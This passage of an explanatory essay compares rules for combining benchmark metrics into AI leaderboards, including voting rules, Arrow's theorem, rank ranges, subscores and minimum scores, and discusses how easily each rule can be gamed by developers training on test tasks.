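The second family of rules uses only the order of the models on each metric, not the size of their scores. Mean rank averages a model's position over the metrics, and mean win rate averages the share of other models it beats on each metric. A model in place r out of n beats n − r of its n − 1 rivals, so the two rules give the same order unless there are ties. Both are versions of the Borda count, a voting method from 1781 that gives each candidate points according to its place on each ballot.

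If we combine models' ranks on each metric instead of their scores, rescaling, squaring or correcting a metric for a noise ceiling can't affect the result, and no metric gains influence because its scores are more spread out. But a one-place lead counts the same however small the difference in scores, which is why Schrimpf and colleagues rejected ranks in 2018.

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, and model A beats model B if A is ahead on more metrics than B is. The plain mean, the mean rank and pairwise majority all give the same order for the six networks in the first Brain-Score table, from DenseNet-169 down to SqueezeNet 1.0, so the choice between these rules doesn't affect the ranking there.

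Different ways of combining scores often produce different rankings. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied voting rules to two older language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. On GLUE, every rule put the same system first. But Kendall's tau between the full Borda count ranking and the plain-mean ranking was only .41 on GLUE and .24 on SuperGLUE. The human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places, depending on the rule.

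The trouble with voting shows most clearly when the metrics conflict. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined HELM, a framework that records several metrics for each model. It has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, its documentation. They used its results on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, which has 57 subjects. On formal logic, three of the models scored as follows, where less time and a shorter answer are better:

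| | Accuracy | Time, seconds | Answer length, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .65 | .49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | .49 | .32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | .40 | .41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so comparing them in pairs gives no overall winner. The French philosopher Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. Averaging the ranks doesn't pick a winner either, because each model comes first, second and third once, which makes a three-way tie.

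Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That count makes cycles look more common than they are, because they searched every set of three metrics from a list of six and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle. When they fixed the metrics as accuracy, time and length and tried 83 different sets of models, pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 81% of cases. Cycles are therefore common enough to break a leaderboard occasionally, but most sets of models in that test had none.

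Mean rank always produces an order, but the order of two models can depend on a third. On high-school world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on time but not GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

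Rofin and colleagues measured the same weakness on GLUE. They started with two random systems, added the rest one at a time, and counted how often an added system changed the order of the first two. With the Borda count this happened about eight times on average. It never happened with the plain or the geometric mean, because each system's mean doesn't depend on the other systems' scores. If you standardise the scores on the models in the table, though, adding a model can change the order under these means too.

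### Arrow's theorem

No cleverer voting rule can avoid all of these problems at once. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1950 for elections, and Gordienko and colleagues restate it with metrics as the voters and models as the candidates. With at least two metrics and at least three models, no rule that works from the metrics' rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
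- **Social ordering:** the result is a single consistent ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every metric puts model A above model B, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the result for A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two, and never on where the other models stand.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single metric whose order always prevails, whatever the other metrics show.

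Pairwise majority can fail to produce a consistent ranking, as formal logic shows. Mean rank violates independence because adding a model can change the order of two others, as happened with Llama-2. Ranking by accuracy alone meets the other four conditions but violates non-dictatorship, because the other metrics have no effect on the ranking.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the plain mean, because the mean uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The mean meets the theorem's other conditions, but the sizes have to be meaningful. If a point on V4 isn't comparable to a point on behaviour, the mean avoids the theorem only by assuming that it is.

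The theorem shows that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but a particular leaderboard may never produce a combination that makes its rule fail.

### When majority voting does work

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found that pairwise majority always gives a consistent order if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd. Rankings are single-peaked if you can arrange the models along one line so that each metric has a single best point, and models do worse on that metric the further they lie from that point on either side. Size might give such a line, with the smallest models doing best on speed and a large one doing best on accuracy. In this case pairwise majority also meets the other conditions, apart from universal domain.

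With three models, the rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last, because you can put that model in the middle. On formal logic, each of the three comes last once, so the rankings are not single-peaked. On the subject of human aging, Gordienko and colleagues compared an earlier GPT-4, a later GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The later GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and the earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest answers, but the earlier GPT-4 never came last. It beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, so the pairwise comparisons give a consistent order.

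Combining the 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics gives 3,486 settings. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them, or 41%. That count drops to 1,342 if you break ties in the opposite alphabetical order. Black's guarantee also needs an odd number of metrics, which only 975 of the 1,426 settings have.

The single-peaked condition holds much more often when the metrics are similar. HELM has four versions of accuracy that differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked throughout in 411 of 415 settings. When the set included time or length, they were single-peaked throughout in 1,015 of 3,071. So majority voting is safest when the metrics are nearly the same, and then almost any other rule would work too.

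A consistent order can also come from one kind of metric outvoting another. With two versions of accuracy and one measure of time or length, pairwise majority was consistent in 99.94% of cases. With one version of accuracy and both efficiency measures, it was consistent in 81%. This is probably because the two versions of accuracy nearly always agree and have two of the three votes, so the final order is mostly the accuracy order. Brain-Score's behavioural metrics, several of which share a dataset, would form a similar bloc. Rofin and colleagues suggest weighting each metric by one divided by the size of its group, which prevents this but requires someone to decide what the groups are.

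Voting also makes small measurement errors matter more, because a tiny lead earns a full vote. Gordienko and colleagues looked at cases where majority voting on accuracy, time and length gave a consistent order, and checked whether changing the models' running times by up to 5% could alter it. Such changes could alter the ranking in 19% of these cases and change the winner in 8%.

Single-peaked rankings were much rarer outside HELM. In a collection of 80 datasets comparing ordinary classification methods on accuracy and two kinds of running time, none had them. Pairwise majority still gave a consistent order on 40 of the datasets. On another 21, the majority results contained a cycle, but one method still beat every other. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the majority results directly when the rankings aren't single-peaked. If no method beats all the rest, they suggest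 finding the smallest group whose members all beat every method outside it, then choosing from that group based on what matters most for the application.

### Leaving some models unranked

A more cautious rule is to rank one model above another only if it is better on at least one metric and no worse on any other. If each model is better on some metric, the two are incomparable, so the result is a partial ranking. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) apply this rule to optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training.

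In one study, researchers compared three optimisers on eight training problems by final performance and by speed, which gave eight partial rankings. Instead of averaging the rankings, they calculated how typical each one was of the set. The least typical came from a network learning to predict the text of *War and Peace*. On that problem the plainest optimiser beat the two that are supposed to improve on it, which a single average would have hidden.

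This rule needs no exchange rate between metrics, and adding a model never changes the order of two others. But it may leave many pairs of models unordered. It orders only seven of the 15 pairs among the six Brain-Score networks, and it ranks no network above DenseNet-169, ResNet-101 or VGG-19. With many weakly related metrics, it would order almost no pairs.

### Which rules are hardest to game?

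A developer can also climb a leaderboard by training a model on the benchmark's own questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated the smallest number of tasks each model on a leaderboard would have to train on to reach first place under each of four rules for combining scores. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else.

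They did this for 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table gives the median over all the models:

| | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The plain mean rewards large jumps on a few tasks. If a model trails the leader by .15 on average over 57 subjects, it has to gain 57 × .15 = 8.55 points in total to catch up. If training raises the model's score on a subject from .30 to 1.00, the model gains .70, so it needs only 13 such subjects.

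Mean win rate limits such gains, because first place on a task counts the same however large the lead. Suppose the leader beats 95% of its rivals on an average task and the cheating model beats 50%. Even if the cheating model wins every task it trains on, it has to train on about 90% of the tasks to average 95%. Under pairwise majority, it has to train on only close to 50% of them, because it needs to match each rival on only half the tasks.

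Mean win rate is clearly harder to game than the plain mean, but the medians across all models overstate its protection, because the models most likely to reach first place by cheating are already near the top and need to cheat on less. Among the quarter of models with the best mean scores, the median number of MMLU subjects a model would have to cheat on to reach first place was 6.5 under the plain mean and 21 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was 9 tasks under the plain mean and 18 under mean win rate. These numbers are better for comparing rules than for predicting how much cheating would be needed, because they assume that cheating produces perfect scores, which real contamination rarely does.

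Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This doesn't protect leaderboards in practice, because benchmarks are small enough for standard software to solve the problem. The whole study ran on a laptop in under two hours.

The rule that is least affected by training on the test is also the one whose results depend on which models are in the table. A developer who can't train on 90% of the tasks might do better to submit a few extra models that score between its own model and a rival on some tasks, which lowers the rival's position. This is easy on open leaderboards. For example, the 4,507 entries on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts.

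HELM originally used mean win rate because its tests used metrics on different scales. In 2025, its newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, used the mean score instead, because win rates depend on the other models and are sensitive to small differences in scores. Both methods have good arguments for them, so the choice depends on whether the organisers worry more about cheating or instability.

### Every rule still needs an exchange rate

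All the tests of cheating used accuracy on every task, so the tasks at least shared a unit. Where the components are as different as Brain-Score's, the rules that use the size of the scores differ in how much behaviour they trade for V4. Take a network with the average scores of the 2018 table, and suppose it gains .010 on V4. This is the loss on behaviour that would leave its composite unchanged:

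| | Equivalent loss on behaviour |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | .005 |
| Plain mean | .010 |
| Min-max scaling | .035 |
| Standardising | .041 |

The largest rate is eight times the smallest. Mean rank has no fixed rate, because the value of a gain depends on how many other networks the improved network overtakes.

The scores don't show which of these rates is right, just as they don't show which weights are right for a plain mean. A better rule is useful because it can stop a change of units, an outlier or a new model from accidentally changing the ranking, but no rule can make different components measure the same thing.

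## What should a leaderboard report when its metrics disagree?

If no formula can make unlike metrics measure the same thing, the organisers have to decide how much of the disagreement to show. Combining the scores less makes the result depend less on an arbitrary exchange rate between metrics, but it also makes the result harder for readers to use.

There are good reasons to combine metrics even when they disagree. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to country indices, describes two camps. Aggregators believe that a summary number can capture something real and that it attracts the media and then policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, because they think the weights are arbitrary. On an AI leaderboard, a single number also helps a firm that can deploy only one model, since it has to trade the metrics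 off somehow. And it gives developers a common target, which was part of the case for Brain-Score. These reasons support publishing a combined score, but they don't favour any particular weights, or publishing the score alone.

Most language-model benchmarks already publish more than one number. In the review by Bean and colleagues, reviewers marked 363 benchmarks as giving scores for subsets of the task and 91 as not doing so. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. Benchmarks therefore seem to lack error bars more often than subscores. The figures are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review covers conference papers rather than leaderboards.

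### Keep the composite, but show what is in it

The easiest improvement is to keep the ranking and publish the component scores, their correlations and each component's influence beside it. Readers of the 2018 Brain-Score table would then have seen that V4 had a third of the weight but almost no influence.

Component scores also let readers apply their own weights. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, weights business results at .7, reliability at .2 and continuity at .1. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores .552 and GPT-5.6 Sol .538. With weights of .5, .4 and .1, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by .619 to .608. You can work out from the published composites that Gemini has the better business score (.440 against .398) and GPT-5.6 Sol the better reliability score (about .80 against .72). If continuity keeps its .1, GPT-5.6 Sol leads for any reader who gives reliability a weight above about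 .31. The top four and the last place are the same under all the weightings that *StoreBench* reports.

A single robustness figure is less useful than the component scores. *BenchScope* (2026) removed one of six benchmarks from a composite covering thousands of language models. Kendall's tau with the full ranking was .946, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. *FinTrace*, whose plain mean gives two thirds of the weight to metrics scored by a language model, reports both tau and how many of its top three and top five models stay in place. That count is more relevant than tau for readers choosing among the best models.

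*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) recommends reporting a different measure alongside the average, one that shows how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. Readers can then tell when the average hides large differences. But a model that is equally mediocre in every subdomain gets a good evenness score, and the measure doesn't show which subdomain is weak, so it can't replace the component scores.

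A leaderboard can do all of this and still report a single number, so the arguments for having one still hold. But people may keep quoting that number and ignore the rest.

### Give each model a range of ranks

A leaderboard can instead recompute the ranking under many defensible choices and publish each model's range of ranks. The OECD handbook calls this uncertainty analysis. It goes as follows:

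1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as the weights, the scaling, the formula and which components to include.
2. Give each choice a set of options and a probability for each option.
3. Draw a random combination of options, compute the composite and record every model's rank.
4. Repeat this many times, then report each model's median rank and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

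Sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of the variation in a model's rank comes from each choice.

Take three models and two metrics, where the composite gives weight w to metric 1 and 1 − w to metric 2. The last four columns give each model's rank as w goes from 0 to 1:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | w below .43 | .43 to .54 | .54 to .67 | above .67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .80 | .40 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
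| Model B | .50 | .75 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model C | .60 | .55 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Model B's composite is .75 − .25w and Model A's is .40 + .40w, so they are equal at w = .35/.65 ≈ .54. With equal weights, B leads A by .625 to .600. If any weight is allowed, A and B can each rank anywhere from first to third, and C can rank second or third. These ranges are correct but too wide to be of much use. If only weights from .45 to .55 are plausible, A and B take the first two places, in an order that depends on w, and C is always third.

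Now suppose that the organisers also can't decide whether to divide metric 2 by a noise ceiling of .8. With two options for the weight and two for the scaling, there are four rankings:

| | w = .45, raw | w = .55, raw | w = .45, divided | w = .55, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The usual sensitivity measure for a choice X and a model's rank Y is

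S = Var(average of Y for each option of X) / Var(Y)

Model A's ranks have a variance of .5. Its average rank is 2.5 at w = .45 and 1.5 at w = .55, and those two averages have a variance of .25, so S = .25/.5 = .5 for the weight. S is also .5 for the scaling, so the two choices together account for all the variance. For Model B, S is only 1/3 for each choice. The remaining third is an interaction, because B loses first place under only one combination of weight and scaling. To include interactions, you can hold every other choice fixed, measure how much Y varies with X, average the results over the settings of the other choices, and divide by Y's total variance. This total effect is 2/3 for each of B's choices.

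The OECD handbook runs the full procedure on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking based on eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling. It varied the scaling, the formula, the method of setting weights, which of 20 experts set them, and whether to drop an indicator. Across 23 countries, the average country moved almost three places from its original rank. For that average shift, these were the sensitivities:

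| Choice | Alone | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for combining indicators | .245 | .425 |
| Dropping an indicator | .148 | .435 |
| Which expert | .068 | .402 |
| Method of setting weights | .038 | .327 |
| Scaling | .000 | .008 |

Taken one at a time, the choices explain only half of the variation, so varying just the weights, as most benchmark papers do, could make a ranking look much more stable than it is. The tiny effect of scaling may not carry over to leaderboards like Brain-Score, where rescaling changes the components' influence a lot.

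When the handbook's second analysis fixed the formula as a weighted mean, the ranking became much more stable. Fixing the formula is reasonable if the organisers have decided how far one indicator may make up for another. The range should cover only choices that they consider equally defensible, because including a formula they would never use adds noise.

How far the weights may vary matters as much as which choices are in the list. *BenchScope* drew 10,000 random sets of weights for its six benchmarks. When every set of weights was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of draws and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven. A published rank range therefore means little unless the organisers also publish the range of weights behind it.

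A high overall correlation can hide large changes in individual ranks. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of how well resourced the world's languages are, multiplied each of its six weights by a random factor between .5 and 1.5. The resulting rankings had a rank correlation of .941 with the default order, but the languages' ranks had a median range of 514 places.

A leaderboard can state in a sentence or two which results hold when the weights change. In *LivingArena* (2026), language models write questions for one another and also answer them. GPT-5.5 ranks first whatever the balance between the two roles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview is second if only answering counts, but fifth once questioning has a quarter of the weight. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models adapt their register to a prompt, reports that the same four models came top under every composite rule it tried,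 but that the order within the top three depended on the weights.

Rank ranges give people most of what they want from a single number. They don't name a clear winner when the top models' ranges overlap, which makes the results less interesting to report. But they give developers a better target than a lead of .001, and they let buyers see which models are close enough to choose between on price.

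### Report separate scores, if they add information

Brain-Score could drop the overall score and publish separate neural and behavioural rankings. Each would still be an average, but readers would no longer have to accept a particular weighting of neural scores against behavioural ones. The two rankings would also suit different purposes. Höfling and colleagues argue that an ordinary alignment score may be enough for a tool that predicts neural activity, but that claims about the brain's computations need stronger evidence.

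Splitting a score makes each part less reliable because it rests on less data. Educational testers have studied this problem for decades because students want to know their results in algebra as well as in mathematics overall. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed reporting a subscore only if the observed subscore gives a better estimate of the true subscore than the total score does. The true subscore is the average a person would get over endless versions of the same subtest.

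Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) measures how much better an estimate is than guessing the average score for everyone. A PRMSE of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means a perfect estimate. The observed subscore's PRMSE equals its reliability, and the total's PRMSE equals the squared correlation between the total and the true subscore.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply this to an exam for primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

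| | Subscore's PRMSE | Total's PRMSE | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | .71 | .72 | No |
| Mathematics | .85 | .76 | Yes |
| Social studies | .67 | .74 | No |
| Science | .72 | .79 | No |

So a candidate's total predicts her true science score better than her science score does. The module also reports a survey in which 16 of 25 exams had no subscore worth reporting. As a rough guide, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about .85 after correcting for noise.

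Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut:

value = 1.15 + .51 × reliability − .67 × correlation with the rest of the test

where the correlation is again corrected for noise, and a value above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. A reliability of .59 and a correlation of .82 give .90, so that subscore should go. They fitted the equation to simulated exams, so it is only a rough guide for AI benchmarks.

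By Haberman's test, V4 is the column most worth publishing in the 2018 Brain-Score table, even though it has little effect on the composite. Suppose V4 has a reliability of only .45, the pessimistic figure from earlier, and its errors are independent of the other scores. The composite's PRMSE for the true V4 score is then about .04, far below .45, so even a very noisy V4 column adds a lot. If behaviour has a reliability of .80, its column barely passes, because the composite is already nearly the behavioural score and has a PRMSE of .79 for it.

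Subscores are harder to justify for language models. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested whether the eight subject scores of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, reflect separate abilities. They ran 29 models on 428 multiple-choice questions and compared the results with simulated models that had only one ability. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, against 3.1% in the simulations, so questions don't cluster by subject. But the median rank correlation between subjects was .43, well below the .68 that a single ability would produce, so model rankings shift between subjects by more than chance. Their simulations would usually have detected abilities that correlate at .8 or less, so any separate abilities are probably closely related. This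 evidence doesn't justify calling one model "best at chemistry" on a leaderboard.

If a subscore fails Haberman's test, you can take a weighted average of it and the total. In the teachers' exam, this raised the PRMSE for language arts from .71 to .80. The averaging pulls an unusual result towards what the total would predict, which reduces noise but makes it harder to spot a model that really is unusual. The test is also unreliable when there are few models. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores sampling variability, and leaderboards often have dozens of models where exams have thousands of candidates.

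A leaderboard that reports separate scores has no single winner. It therefore attracts less attention and gives researchers several targets instead of one, but it probably helps users choose a model, since few of them need neural and behavioural scores weighted in fixed proportions.

### Leave some pairs unranked

A leaderboard can also publish only a partial order, like the one Rodemann and Blocher used for optimisers. In this order, a model ranks above another only if it dominates the other, meaning it is no worse on any component and better on at least one. This is the extreme case of a rank range, because a model scores higher than another under every set of positive weights exactly when it dominates the other. In the three-model example, no model dominates another, so the rule orders none of the pairs.

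The dominance rule is mainly useful for producing a shortlist of models that no other model dominates. Whatever positive weights a buyer gives the metrics, the model with the highest weighted average is on that list. If 100 models have unrelated scores on two metrics, about 5 make the list. With five unrelated metrics, about 44 do, which hardly narrows the buyer's choice. The rule therefore works best with few metrics, or with metrics that mostly agree.

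A model that is far ahead on four metrics but behind by .001 on the fifth doesn't dominate, even though the .001 may be noise. Ignoring differences that don't exceed some margin fixes this but can create cycles, so organisers who use a margin have to check for them. Suppose the margin is one point and there are three metrics. A leads B by two points on the first, B leads C by two on the second, and C leads A by two on the third. In each pair, the leader trails by one point on the other two metrics. Those one-point deficits are ignored, so A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

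A partial order gives developers almost no common target, because they can reach the shortlist by excelling at one metric and neglecting the rest. It therefore poorly suits Brain-Score's aim of rewarding models that do well on every benchmark.

### Set minimum scores

Sometimes no score on one component, however high, should make up for a low score on another. The OECD handbook gives the example of an analyst who decides that economic growth can't compensate for a loss of social cohesion, in which case neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean is suitable. A leaderboard can instead set a minimum for the second component and rank only the models that reach it. If that component is a safety test, a model that fails can't make up for it with better coding, as it could if the test were only given extra weight.

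Minimums are simple to explain, and they can keep a single ranking among the models that pass. But a small measurement error can exclude a model. If the minimum is 90% on a test of 100 questions, a model that would get 92% in the long run fails nearly one time in five. With 1,000 questions, it fails about one time in a hundred. With five such tests of 100 questions and independent errors, the same model would miss at least one minimum about 60% of the time. A metric with a minimum therefore needs a longer test than one that is only averaged, or a rule that excludes a model only when its whole confidence interval is below the minimum.

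Whoever sets the minimum also has to justify it. For a safety test, it could be based on the harm that a given failure rate would cause. For brain-likeness, a natural minimum is that a model should match a person's brain as well as another person's brain does, a standard Höfling and colleagues adopt from earlier work. On their regression measure, the best models already reach this level in almost every brain area, so the minimum would exclude weak models but not rank the best ones. They saw no such saturation on their other measure, which compares how the model and the brain group the same videos. The same minimum would be much harder to reach there, so the choice of metric would determine which models qualify.
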